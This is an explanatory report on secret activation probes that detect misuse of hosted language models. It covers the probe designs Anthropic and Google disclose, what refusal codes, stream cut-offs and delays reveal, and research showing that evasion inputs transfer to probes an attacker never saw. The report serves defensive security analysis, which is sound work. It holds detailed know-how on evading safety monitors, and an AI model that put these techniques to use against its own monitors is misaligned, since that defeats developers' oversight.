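# Hiding probe weights and scores as a defense for activation-based misuse detectors

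## What is a misuse probe, and what about it can be kept secret?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time. Companies such as Anthropic and Google run their models on their own machines and let customers use them through apps or an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. A few customers want help with serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a chemical weapon. Developers train their models to refuse, but determined users keep finding ways around the training, so developers also run separate detectors on the traffic.

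A misuse probe is a small classifier that detects misuse of a language model (the host model) using numbers the model has already computed while processing the text. The more obvious detector is a second language model that checks each conversation, which works fairly well but is expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it could double the bill if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe needs far less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model takes about 8 billion. Google has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, and Anthropic has built one into the safeguards of Claude.

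A simple probe is a few thousand numbers in a file, which the developer can keep private. The protection this gives is hard to estimate because there are at least eight separate things to hide, and an outsider may be able to work out some of them or do without them.

### From prompt to block

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the next layer takes as input and changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies four open models whose activations have between 3,584 and 5,120 entries. Training, rather than a designer, determines what the entries represent. The activations for harmful and harmless requests tend to fall in somewhat different regions of the vector space, and a probe uses this difference to tell the requests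 apart.

The simplest kind, the linear probe, turns an activation into a score like this:

score = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation and w is a list of weights, one for each entry of x. The expression w·x is the sum of the entries of x, each multiplied by its weight. The offset b shifts this sum up or down, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total z to a score between 0 and 1. To find w and b, the developer runs labelled examples of harmful and harmless text through the host model, records the activations, and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. A few hundred examples are enough, according to Tsatsos, who trained probes on 450.

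For example, a probe for an activation of three numbers might have weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), an offset b = −1 and a threshold of 0.7, above which the system blocks the request. A request for malicious software might produce the activation (1.5, 0.2, 0.8). Multiplying each number by its weight gives 3, −0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 3.2. Adding the offset gives 2.2, and the sigmoid of 2.2 is 0.90, so the system blocks the request. A request for a soup recipe might produce (0.4, 0.9, 0.6), which comes to −0.8 after the offset and scores 0.31, so it passes.

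Adding (1, 2, 0) to the first activation moves the vector a long way but leaves the score at 0.90, because the first weight adds 2 and the second subtracts 2. Only movement along the direction of w changes the score, as Tsatsos points out, and this movement is at right angles to w. The weights therefore seem like the thing to hide, since someone who has them knows which changes to an activation affect the score, though not which words would cause those changes.

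In a working system, the host model computes activations for every token of the request, and the developer must also decide which layer or layers to take them from. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), a study of how jailbreaks work inside models, harmfulness probes were right 76% of the time in the shallow layers and up to 93% in later ones. Google's team uses a layer from the middle of the model. Anthropic's probe uses all the layers, because attacks succeeded more often whenever the researchers used fewer.

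The probe then has to combine its token scores into one verdict. Simple averaging fails badly on long documents, because pages of harmless text can hide the effect of one harmful passage on the average. Kramár and colleagues settled on taking the highest average over any short run of tokens. Cunningham and colleagues score the answer as the model writes it and keep a running average, so that one odd token can't trigger the detector.

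If the final score exceeds the threshold, the system can refuse, cut the answer short, or pass the exchange to a detector that uses more compute, an arrangement called a cascade. Google's version has two thresholds. The system lets through exchanges that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. With about 8% of cases going to the language model, the two detectors together made fewer errors than either alone, although the error bars are wide.

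### False positives, and why recall comes with a condition

XSTest, a public collection of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, along with harmful counterparts, includes the routine programming question "How can I kill a Python process?" Suppose its activation in the toy example is (1.2, 0.4, 0.8). The score is then 0.80, and the system blocks a harmless question, which is a false positive. Raising the threshold to 0.85 lets the question through and still blocks the malicious software example, which scores 0.90, but it also lets through every harmful request that scores 0.80.

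Any detector can catch more harmful cases by flagging more cases overall, so catch rate alone is a poor measure of how good a detector is. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) therefore sets every detector's threshold to raise the same number of false alarms before comparing what they catch. A common version of this is recall at 1% false positives, which is the share of harmful cases a detector catches when its threshold flags at most 1% of benign ones.

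A 1% false positive rate is high for a public service. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. A probe with 90% recall at that rate catches 90 of them but also flags about 10,000 innocent requests, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests is harmful. Developers therefore aim for a lower rate. When Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold, they count an error on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and Cunningham and colleagues compare their classifiers at a refusal rate of 0.1% on a public collection of real chats.

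Measured recall also depends on which benign and harmful requests are in the test. At the same threshold, Google's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. It missed 8.6% of plainly worded attack requests and 42% of those that another model had disguised. Tsatsos found that thresholds transferred even less well between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught between 19% and 34% of those in a second public collection, and at their default setting the probes flagged 29% to 42% of that collection's benign but alarming prompts. So we can't compare one claim that secrecy raises recall with another unless we know which benign and harmful prompts each used.

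### Eight things to hide

| What the developer can hide | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|
| Probe weights (w and b) | Compute the score of any activation, and see which changes lower it |
| Layer | Train a stand-in probe at the same place in the host model |
| Architecture (how the probe combines tokens and layers) | Build a stand-in of the same design, and look up its published weaknesses |
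| Training data | Fit a near copy, given the host model; see which kinds of harm the examples leave out |
| Threshold | Judge how far a known score lies from a block |
| Score | Learn from each query whether a change brought the input closer to passing |
| Which component blocked | Concentrate on that component and leave the rest alone |
| Host model's weights | Compute activations for any text in private, with no queries for the developer to notice |

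A stand-in probe is one that an outsider trains as a substitute for the hidden one.

The items in the table are much less useful to an outsider separately than together. Probe weights are close to useless without the host model, since the outsider has no activations to multiply them by, and a threshold is useless to someone who never sees a score. The host model is much more useful on its own, because anyone who has it can collect a few hundred examples and train a substitute probe.

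Publishing some details of a probe can reveal others. A linear probe fitted by ordinary logistic regression has a single best solution, so an outsider with the same host model, layer, training data and settings can reproduce its weights. Keeping the weights secret is therefore useless if the rest is published. Training more elaborate probes gives less predictable results. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and found that the results varied, substantially for some designs.

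Knowing a probe's architecture can also help an attacker. In Google's tests, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, while the selected design missed 3%. An outsider who learned that a service used the averaging probe would have little need for its weights, because they could put their attacks in very long prompts.

An outsider often cannot tell which component blocked an exchange unless the developer says so. The host model itself may have refused, a probe may have flagged the exchange, or a second classifier may have overruled the earlier components. In Anthropic's system, the decision on an escalated exchange combines the probe's and the classifier's scores, so there may be no single component responsible.

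### Who sees what

Researchers who study attacks on classifiers sort attackers by what they can see, usually with a scheme from image recognition. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists four situations, and NIST (2025), the American standards institute, also classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's knowledge and capabilities. The four situations apply to probes as follows.

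An attacker with white-box access has the weights of both the host model and the probe, and can work out in private how any change to the input changes the score. An attacker with score access can send queries and see the probe's score for each, but doesn't have the weights. An attacker with decision-only access learns only whether the system accepted or blocked each query. An attacker with no access to the target can train a substitute detector, find inputs that fool it, and rely on transfer, which means that an input made to fool one detector also fools another that the attacker never queried.

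*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) established attackers who see only a model's decisions as a separate category, because real applications rarely reveal scores. Hiding scores is therefore normal, and attacks that need them have little relevance to most services.

A probe is separate from the host model it reads, so a company may well run a publicly downloadable model with a private probe attached. The attacker then has everything except the probe's few thousand parameters, which makes this the cleanest test of how much protection hiding a probe provides. Image classifiers usually have no equivalent case, because each is a single network that the attacker either has or lacks.

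Attackers can also combine these positions, for instance by preparing an attack on a stand-in and then checking it with a few real queries. A query limit constrains attackers who learn from scores or decisions, but not those who work entirely in private.

Whether probes need secrecy more than other detectors do is debatable. *Activation Monitoring*, a workshop paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, reports that probes resist attacks better than text classifiers at every level of access, but it also reports that those classifiers break easily. Kramár and colleagues concede that their improvements do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

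### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have long distrusted defenses that depend on nobody knowing how they work. This distrust dates back to January 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army's cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and may fall into enemy hands without harm. This requirement covers the tables, code dictionaries and machines, but not the key, a small changeable item that two correspondents agree on. His reason was that many people have to hold the tables and dictionaries, and any engagement involving one of them may expose the system. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

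*Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an encyclopedia entry by Petitcolas (2023), gives the modern wording, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and that designers should treat everything else as public. Petitcolas draws a more general rule from it, that secrets should be few and easy to replace because every secret is a place where a system can break. The advice to make secrets easy to replace comes from Kerckhoffs's third requirement, which Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think people often forget.

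Kerckhoffs thought a changeable key was essential, but he warned that an army shouldn't count on being able to change it during the upheavals of a long campaign. He also rejected the argument that a few hours of secrecy were enough, because an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later message in the same key. A detector has the same weakness, because anyone who finds a way past it can keep using that method until the developer changes something.

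If a probe has a key, it is most likely the weights, since they are compact and the developer can train new ones. But a cipher key can be picked at random, so that full knowledge of the method gives no hint of it, whereas a probe's weights are learned from data, and other people have similar data. Experiments are needed to show whether those people would end up with a similar probe.

There is still nothing wrong with keeping a design private. A wiki article at Tel Aviv University, also called *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, repeats a story that American government evaluators used to assume that serial number 1 of any new device was delivered to the Kremlin. The article adds that a device designed with that assumption may as well be kept secret, since secrecy is one more obstacle for an attacker. British codebreakers lost time on the German Enigma machine because they did not know a simple piece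 of its internal wiring.

Researchers can measure whether secrecy is one hurdle for attackers or the whole defense. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a probe catches 90% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate when the attackers know nothing about it. The developer then publishes everything about the probe, and the attackers adapt. If recall falls to 60%, secrecy accounted for 30 percentage points of the original recall, and the other 60 didn't depend on it. If recall falls to zero, the defense depended entirely on secrecy.

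A leak should do less harm when other safeguards back up the probe, but only if they are independent of it, and often they are not. In a cascade, the more compute-intensive classifier examines only the inputs the probe flags, so it never sees an input that gets past the probe. The host model's refusals may be no more independent. Mishra and colleagues found that activations just before the answer begins could be used to detect 44% of harmful prompts, against 32% for the model's refusals at the same false-alarm rate. But those readings largely tracked whether the model would refuse, so a framing that makes the host model less likely to refuse would tend to lower such a probe's score as well.

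## What do developers disclose, and what does a blocked user see?

Anthropic and Google have both published papers that describe their probes in enough detail for another developer to copy the designs, but the papers leave out the numbers an outsider would need to compute a score. Anthropic's public documentation adds many details about what happens when the system blocks a customer's request.

### Anthropic's design

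The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes its answer. If the score passes an escalation threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, which Anthropic made by training its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 for the job. The system then combines the two results:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

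Each z is a logit, the number that goes into the sigmoid. The request for malicious software in the earlier toy example had a probe logit of 2.2. If the classifier rates that request harmless, with a logit of −3, the combined logit is 1.21 − 1.35 = −0.14, a score of 0.47. If the classifier gives it +3, the combined logit is 2.56 and the score is 0.93. The probe's logit therefore affects the final decision as well as which exchanges get a closer look, so an input that lowers the probe's score is more likely to pass even if the system still escalates it.

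Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The full system flagged 0.05%, clearing about 99% of the exchanges the probe had escalated. In separate tests, people trying to break the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

The paper also explains how Anthropic trains such a probe. The difficulty is that each training label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score an answer that is still being written. Two conversations might open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one of them might go on to ask about weapons. Ordinary training would label the shared opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and so push its score towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the logits over 16 tokens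 at a time and giving more weight to the errors at high-scoring positions:

loss = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ)

Here z̄_t is the average logit of the 16 tokens ending at token t, and the sum in the denominator runs over every position s in the exchange. The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, σ is the sigmoid, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the standard penalty for a score far from its label. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. If the average logits at three positions are −4, −1 and 3, the weights are about 0.001, 0.018 and 0.981. The harmless-looking opening therefore has almost no effect on training, and a confident alarm in a harmless conversation receives a heavy penalty.

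Anyone with their own host model could follow this recipe. Cunningham and colleagues report that using more than about a quarter of their training examples did not help. They do not publish the examples, the probe's weights or the production system's thresholds. The all-layer probe comes from their experiments on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They don't state whether the production version also reads every layer, though it presumably does.

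The published rates partly make up for the missing thresholds. An outsider could set a stand-in probe to escalate 5.5% of ordinary chats without knowing Anthropic's threshold. The match would be rough because the outsider's sample of chats would differ from Anthropic's traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues did not test how close it would be.

### Google's design

Kramár and colleagues wrote their paper as a case study for other developers who want to deploy probes. They describe many more designs, with formulas for about half a dozen and program outlines for two others that an automated search produced.

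The design they selected passes each activation through a small neural network and then looks at the text through a sliding window of 10 tokens. Within the window it takes a weighted average of the token scores:

v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j

Both sums run over the 10 tokens that end at token t. The value v_j is the score of token j, and α_j is a weight that depends on the token's activation, so training can determine which tokens matter. The final score is the highest v̄_t anywhere in the text. For example, if a window shortened to three tokens has scores 0.5, 4 and 0.2 and weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the weighted average is 3.27 and the plain average is 1.57. The probe runs 10 of these weightings in parallel.

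Kramár and colleagues don't specify which of the middle layers the activations come from. They describe each training dataset and quote a few prompts, such as a harmless request to explain the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. They publish the formula for choosing the threshold, including how heavily each type of error counts, but not the threshold's numerical value.

In Google's cascade, a high enough probe score leads to a flag by itself, and in uncertain cases the language model's verdict replaces the probe's. Anthropic's system instead averages the classifier's logit with the probe's score, so the classifier affects every decision on an escalated exchange. Google's experiments cover only what users send, and Kramár and colleagues name monitoring the model's answers as future work.

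It is unclear how closely the published design matches the one Google runs. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the paper reports that the findings "informed" the probes Google has since put into Gemini, but it does not specify the design, layer or cascade those probes use. An outsider who carefully rebuilt the paper's selected probe might therefore end up with a different probe from the one in Gemini.

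The table compares what the two companies disclose about each of the eight things a developer can hide.

| Detail | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | Hidden | Hidden |
| Layer | All layers in the experiments; not restated for production | Middle of the model in the experiments; number hidden |
| Architecture | Published, with the training loss and the 0.55/0.45 weighting | Several designs published; the deployed one not named |
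| Training data | Hidden; method of producing it described | Hidden; types of prompt described, a few quoted |
| Threshold | Hidden; escalation and flag rates published | Hidden; formula for choosing it published |
| Score | Not among the documented fields of a refusal | Not stated |
| Which component blocked | API identifies classifier blocks and usually the policy area, but not the probe's part in them | Not stated |
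| Host model's weights | Hidden | Hidden |

### Do current models use probes?

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has a probe for cyber misuse. The safety report released with it, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes the same two-stage arrangement as the January paper, including a final decision that combines both verdicts.

The card gives no escalation rate or weighting for this version, but it outlines the training data. Anthropic started with harmful cyber exchanges, adapted them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and repeatedly added attacks produced by automated testers. It also gave more weight to long tasks in which the model acts by itself. The card also says that Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, and that approved security professionals can have some of the blocks removed.

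Newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, also have safety classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers. The guide does not specify whether each classifier includes a probe.

Kramár and colleagues don't say which versions of Gemini use Google's probes. There is less evidence about OpenAI, and it is older. Cunningham and colleagues cite two OpenAI documents from 2025 for a cascade in which a fast filter first checks a text's topic (for example, whether it is about biology), and a classifier that needs more compute runs only if the topic is dangerous. They don't say whether the filter runs on activations or text.

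### What a blocked user sees

The responses below are Claude's, and other companies' products may behave differently. Kramár and colleagues write only that when a score passes the threshold, a system can apply some mitigation instead of simply continuing the answer.

When a Claude classifier declines a programmer's request, the programmer gets a normal response with a code that marks it as a refusal. The response usually names a policy area and gives a one-sentence explanation. Anthropic lists five areas: cyber harm, biological harm, work on competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for everything else. Some refusals fit none of these and have no label. The UK AI Security Institute, whose testing software connects to Claude, documents another field that lists every category a request triggered.

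Anthropic used to disclose less. An older version of its *Streaming refusals* documentation shows a response containing only the refusal code and warns programmers that no further message will come.

Customers can also tell a classifier's block from other kinds of failure. In Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's block carries the refusal code, an input that fails basic validation returns an error, and a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. In Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*, however, the model's own refusals carry the same code as the classifier's, and the category shows which classifier was responsible. By either account, a customer can usually tell whether a classifier or the model refused the request, which is one of the eight things a developer could have hidden.

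The refusal can arrive before the answer starts or partway through it. Claude's API can stream an answer, sending the text piece by piece as the model writes it. If a classifier intervenes during a stream, the text stops and the refusal code follows. Anthropic tells programmers to discard the partial answer, but they have already received it.

Alternatively, a weaker model can answer. Programmers can request this fallback, and the response then names the model that wrote it and marks where the switch happened. In Anthropic's own apps, switching is on by default for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic's most capable generally available models. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice that the model has changed and an answer labelled with the new model's name. If users turn switching off, the conversation pauses until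 they edit the message or send it to another model.

At one point, Anthropic seems to have planned to limit Claude's effectiveness on requests to help develop advanced AI models without users noticing. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion quotes the Fable 5 card's statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". If the quotation is accurate, the policy has since changed, because the current API guide lists this category of request among the visible refusals.

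An attacker would learn less from a silent response, but many honest customers would get a poor answer without knowing why. Anthropic warns that ordinary security work can set off the cyber classifier, and advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research for now.

### What the responses reveal beyond accept or block

A response that shows only whether a request was accepted or blocked carries at most one bit of information. A response from Claude's API has seven possible outcomes (an acceptance, a refusal in one of five named areas, or a refusal without a label), so it can carry at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. In practice the label often adds little. For example, someone who asked for malware could probably guess that the cyber classifier blocked the request.

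Hiding the label would not always hide the policy area. The help page lists Opus 5 as the current fallback for biology and chemistry requests and Opus 4.8 for offensive security requests, so a user of the app could infer the area from which model answers. A user could also narrow down the area from the bill, since Anthropic charges for refusals that come before any output in only three of the five areas. It chose those three because their classifiers raise the fewest false alarms, so anyone can infer from the billing rules that the cyber classifier is less precise.

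The point at which a stream stops carries much more information. A 1,000-token answer could be cut off at any of 1,000 positions, so the position carries up to about 10 bits. It also shows roughly which passage raised the score. As an invented example, suppose the running average of the logits is −3, each new token moves it a tenth of the way towards that token's own logit, and the system stops the answer when the average passes 1. If the model then begins a harmful passage whose tokens each have a logit of 4, the average passes 1 at the ninth token. An observer who knew the design could count back nine tokens to the start of the passage.

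A real cut-off is probably less exact, because the separate classifier also affects the decision. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an earlier classifier that checked tokens in batches, which would blur the position further. The cut-off shows only that the score had become high enough by then, not what the score was. None of the work described here measured how much this would help an attacker.

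Withholding the partial text does not entirely remove this signal. When a customer has asked for the answer in one piece and a fallback model takes over partway through, the API leaves out what the original model wrote but still reports how many tokens it produced before the classifier stopped it, because Anthropic bills for them.

Delays could also be informative. Anthropic documents that when a classifier declines a streamed request before any output and another model takes over, the wait for the first text includes the time spent on the declined attempt. This delay reveals little, because the response already indicates the switch.

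A delay caused by escalation would matter more, since the customer would otherwise not know that escalation had occurred. If the system held back text while the second classifier worked, a pause in an answer that was never blocked would show that the probe's score had passed the escalation threshold. At the rates in Anthropic's shadow run, this would expose about 54,500 exchanges in every million, compared with the 500 that a refusal would expose. This is an inference rather than a measurement, and the published description does not specify whether the answer waits for the second classifier. If the model keeps answering while the classifier runs, there may be no pause to notice. Ordinary variation in network speed and server load would hide a short one.

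The same reasoning suggests a different pattern for a cascade like Google's, though this is also an inference. The system would decide quickly when the probe score is very high or very low, because those scores don't need a second check. A slow decision would suggest a score between the two thresholds. If the probe reads only the user's input and the system waits for its result before starting to answer, there would also be no partial answer to show where the block occurred.

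For about an hour after a conversation falls back to another model, Claude's API sends later turns that allow fallback straight to that model. Anthropic introduced this to avoid paying for attempts that would predictably fail, but it also reduces what a customer can learn, because the original model's classifiers give no new verdict on those turns.

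## Does an input that fools one probe fool another?

Anthropic and Google keep their probes' weights private, so an outsider who wants to prepare an attack without sending suspicious queries has to practise on a stand-in probe. This helps only if inputs that fool the stand-in also fool the hidden probe, which depends largely on how similar the two probes are. They could be quite similar, because training constrains their weights.

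### Is a probe like a secret key?

A probe's weights are similar to a cipher key, but they come from training rather than a random draw, so their size is a poor measure of how hard they are to guess. A linear probe for activations with 4,096 entries takes up about 65,000 bits at 16 bits per weight, far more than a 128-bit cipher key. The difficulty of guessing the weights depends instead on how much uncertainty remains for an outsider who has a similar model and similar examples.

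Probes also differ from cipher keys in that an almost correct probe can be nearly as useful to an attacker as the real one, since many changes to an input that lower one probe's score will also lower the other's. With a modern cipher, a key that is wrong in one bit turns the message into gibberish, so a close guess is no better than a random one.

An outsider who has everything else used to train a probe may still need the same random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), a study of how small differences in computer arithmetic affect probes, trained several hundred probes twice from the same stored activations and found that training was deterministic as long as the seed stayed the same. The study did not measure how much a different seed would change a probe.

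The random seed used in training is the part of a probe most like a secret key, because the developer can pick it at random and no one can infer it from the data. It makes no difference to a fully trained logistic regression, but it matters for the non-linear designs whose results varied in Google's tests. Kramár and colleagues used this variation by training many copies and looking for the ones that did best on held-out data. An outsider would probably struggle to reproduce such a probe exactly, even with the same training examples. But they describe variation in accuracy, and two probes with different accuracy could still miss the same attacks.

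### How far the activations have to move

The simplest measure of similarity between two linear probes is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The comparison makes sense only if both probes use the same layer of the same host model, because otherwise the entries of the two vectors may not refer to the same quantities.

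Let w be the hidden probe's weights and u the stand-in's, both scaled to length 1. The raw score is the logit, w·x + b. If an input moves the activation x a distance s against the stand-in's direction, the hidden probe's raw score becomes

w·(x − s·u) + b = (w·x + b) − s·(w·u)

For vectors of length 1, w·u is the cosine, so the hidden probe's raw score falls by s times the cosine. An attacker might need to lower the raw score by 4, say from 2 to −2, which takes the final score from 0.88 to 0.12. The table gives the distance this requires for four stand-ins with hypothetical cosines.

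| Cosine between stand-in and hidden probe | Shift needed to lower the hidden raw score by 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 (a perfect copy) | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 20 |
| 1/64 (a typical random direction in 4,096 dimensions) | 256 |

The figure of 1/64 comes from a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The squared cosines between any vector and 4,096 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so their average is 1/4,096, and the square root of that is 1/64. A random direction also has an even chance of pointing the wrong way, in which case moving against it would raise the hidden probe's score.

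If an attacker's stand-in has a cosine of 0.8 with the hidden probe, the two directions are about 37 degrees apart, and the attacker has to move the activation only 25% farther than with a perfect copy. At a cosine of 0.2, the angle is 78 degrees and the attacker has to move the activation five times as far as with a perfect copy. By this arithmetic, hiding the weights gives a lot of protection only if the attacker's best stand-in is close to perpendicular to the hidden probe.

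The arithmetic leaves out several complications, though. An API user can change activations only by changing the text, and there may be no wording that moves an activation by the right amount in the right direction. Any wording that does will also move it in other directions, which could raise or lower the hidden score. Working systems score many tokens, and Anthropic's experimental probe used every layer, so an attacker has to lower the score in many places at once. A non-linear probe also has no single direction to compare.

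A long shift in activations can also ruin the answer the attacker wants. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) tried to turn a model's activations almost perpendicular to their original direction without changing what the model wrote. When the cosine between the altered and original activations fell to about 0.3, roughly the value for two unrelated prompts, the model produced mostly incoherent text. The researchers call this result tentative because a better search might succeed. If it holds up, an attacker whose stand-in probe is nearly perpendicular to the hidden one may not be able to compensate with a longer shift.

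The cosine between two probes' weights can also be a poor guide to how they behave on ordinary text. If the harmful requests in a training set nearly always name a weapon and ask for detailed instructions, one probe might rely on the weapon and another on the request for instructions. The two would agree on almost every test prompt even if their weights were at right angles, but a text that disguised only the weapon would fool only the first. Activations also vary much more in some directions than in others. Two probes might differ mainly in directions where activations hardly vary, which would lower the cosine but make little practical difference.

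### A transfer test on Llama 3

Geometry alone can't determine whether an input that fools one probe will fool another, and Bailey and colleagues ran the most direct experiments on this question. They trained several detectors on the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a downloadable model from Meta, using the same collections of harmless and harmful text for each detector.

A mean-difference probe uses the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. A logistic probe is the ordinary linear kind. An MLP probe replaces the linear probe's weighted sum with a small neural network, so its boundary between harmful and harmless can curve. An anomaly detector fits a statistical description of harmless activations and flags anything far from them, so it needs no harmful examples.

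The probes also came in two versions. Input-based probes examine only the last token of the prompt, and generation-based probes examine every token of the answer. Most of the detectors covered several layers and averaged the results.

With white-box access to the host model and one of these probes, the researchers could often cut that probe's recall from 100% to 0% at a 1% false positive rate, while the model still gave harmful answers about 90% of the time. One such attack took about ten minutes of computing. The researchers then tested the same inputs on detectors they had not used to create those inputs.

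| Detector the input was made to fool | Detector tested | Did the input fool it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | MLP probe | Yes |
| Generation-based probe | Input-based probe | Yes |
| Input-based probe | Generation-based probe | No |
| Probe | Anomaly detector | No |
| Anomaly detector | Input-based probe | Yes |
| Anomaly detector | Generation-based probe | Much less |

The paper shows recall for each pair as a shade on a colour scale and describes the pattern in words, so these results are qualitative. The researchers conclude that an attacker may not need to know which monitoring method a developer uses.

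This conclusion holds best for services that scan only prompts, as Google's published experiments do. Inputs made against quite different detectors fooled the input-based probes, so keeping the probe's design secret would have given little protection. The results are more encouraging for a system like Anthropic's, whose probe scores the answer, because inputs made against an input-based probe did not fool generation-based ones. But Anthropic has disclosed that its probe scores answers, so an outsider can build a stand-in that does the same.

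Bailey and colleagues do not explain why fooling a generation-based probe also fools an input-based one. The reason may be that the model computes the answer's activations partly from the prompt's, so an input that makes a whole answer look harmless may also have to change how the model represents the request. An input that only has to disguise the prompt's last token can leave the representation of the rest of the prompt unchanged.

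They suggest a reason for the pattern with anomaly detectors, but label it speculation. To fool a probe, an activation only has to be on the harmless side of a boundary, so it may land where no ordinary activation falls, and an anomaly detector would flag it there. To fool an anomaly detector, the activation has to land among the harmless ones, most of which are also on the harmless side of the probe's boundary.

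A developer could therefore gain some protection by secretly running an anomaly detector alongside a probe. That protection would depend on the secrecy, however, because the researchers also fooled the anomaly detector when they attacked it directly.

### Probes that fail on different inputs

The same paper contains evidence that probes on the same model, trained on the same data, can have quite different weaknesses. Before making any inputs to fool the probes, Bailey and colleagues tested them on seven kinds of ordinary jailbreak, none designed to evade probes. The table gives the recall of the input-based probes at a 1% false positive rate. The quadratic probe is another non-linear design, and the middle column covers jailbreaks in which another language model reworded the requests.

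| Input-based probe | Reworded requests | Average over seven kinds of jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference | 0.4% | 40% |
| Logistic | 64% | 84% |
| MLP | 83% | 90% |
| Quadratic | 94% | 91% |

Almost all the reworded requests got past the mean-difference probe, but the logistic probe caught 64% of them. At least 63% of the requests therefore fooled the mean-difference probe but not the logistic one, although both probes are linear and were fit to the same examples. On another kind of jailbreak, the mean-difference probe caught no attempts, while the other three probes caught all of them.

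These figures are for ordinary jailbreaks, and inputs made to fool a particular probe may behave differently. Still, they show that an outsider who practised on a mean-difference probe could badly overestimate their chances against a better-designed probe. A practice probe is a useful guide only if it is about as hard to fool as the real one.

In the conference version of *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) put more weight on differences between probe architectures than they did in the earlier version. They call their results "nuanced" and report that some architectures are more robust than others, but still conclude that monitors of this kind are not robust to attack.

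### Fooling a probe that nobody aimed at

The attacker in the transfer test had one detector to practise on, but in another experiment Bailey and colleagues fooled many probes without practising on any of them.

Researchers used a version of Llama 3 whose developers had trained it to scramble its activations when it met a harmful request, so that its answer would become incoherent. With white-box access to this hardened model, they searched for inputs that would make it answer anyway, without trying to evade any probe. These inputs produced harmful answers 95% of the time and also got past many of the probes, in several cases with recall at 0%. A second model, hardened by a different method, gave similar results. On the ordinary version of Llama 3, however, probes usually caught inputs that weren't designed to evade them.

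The researchers think a model trained to react to harmful activations must contain something like a harmfulness detector of its own, so an input that gets past this internal detector tends to get past an external one too. If they are right, an attacker can use a host model trained this way to practise evading the probe, even if the probe is completely secret.

The generation-based probes still flagged these inputs, although their scores dropped considerably, and the input-based anomaly detector did better on the hardened model than on the ordinary one. Both results are consistent with the transfer test, where these two kinds of detector were the hardest to fool indirectly.

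### How many directions are there?

An input that fools one probe may not fool another. Bailey and colleagues had an attacker and a defender take turns. The attacker, who had white-box access, found an input that fooled the current probe, and the defender then retrained the probe on everything the attacker had produced so far. Each retrained probe caught all the earlier inputs, but the attacker still found a new one that fooled it, even after more than 70 rounds. This suggests that the model doesn't represent harmfulness along a single direction. If it did, every accurate linear probe would detect that direction, and an attacker could use any of them in place of the hidden probe.

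One version of the defense used several mean-difference probes and added another direction in each round. It failed in the same way, which suggests that harmfulness has more directions than the experiment could exhaust. The researchers acknowledge that the attacker might eventually have run out of new inputs, but they saw no clear sign of it.

Keeping a probe secret can help a developer, because many different directions can serve as a probe and the hidden one may not resemble an outsider's stand-in. Inputs that fooled an earlier probe also failed against one retrained on them, which matters to developers who replace their probes regularly. But the hidden probe has its own weaknesses, and an attacker who obtained its weights would find them quickly.

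### How far do these results reach?

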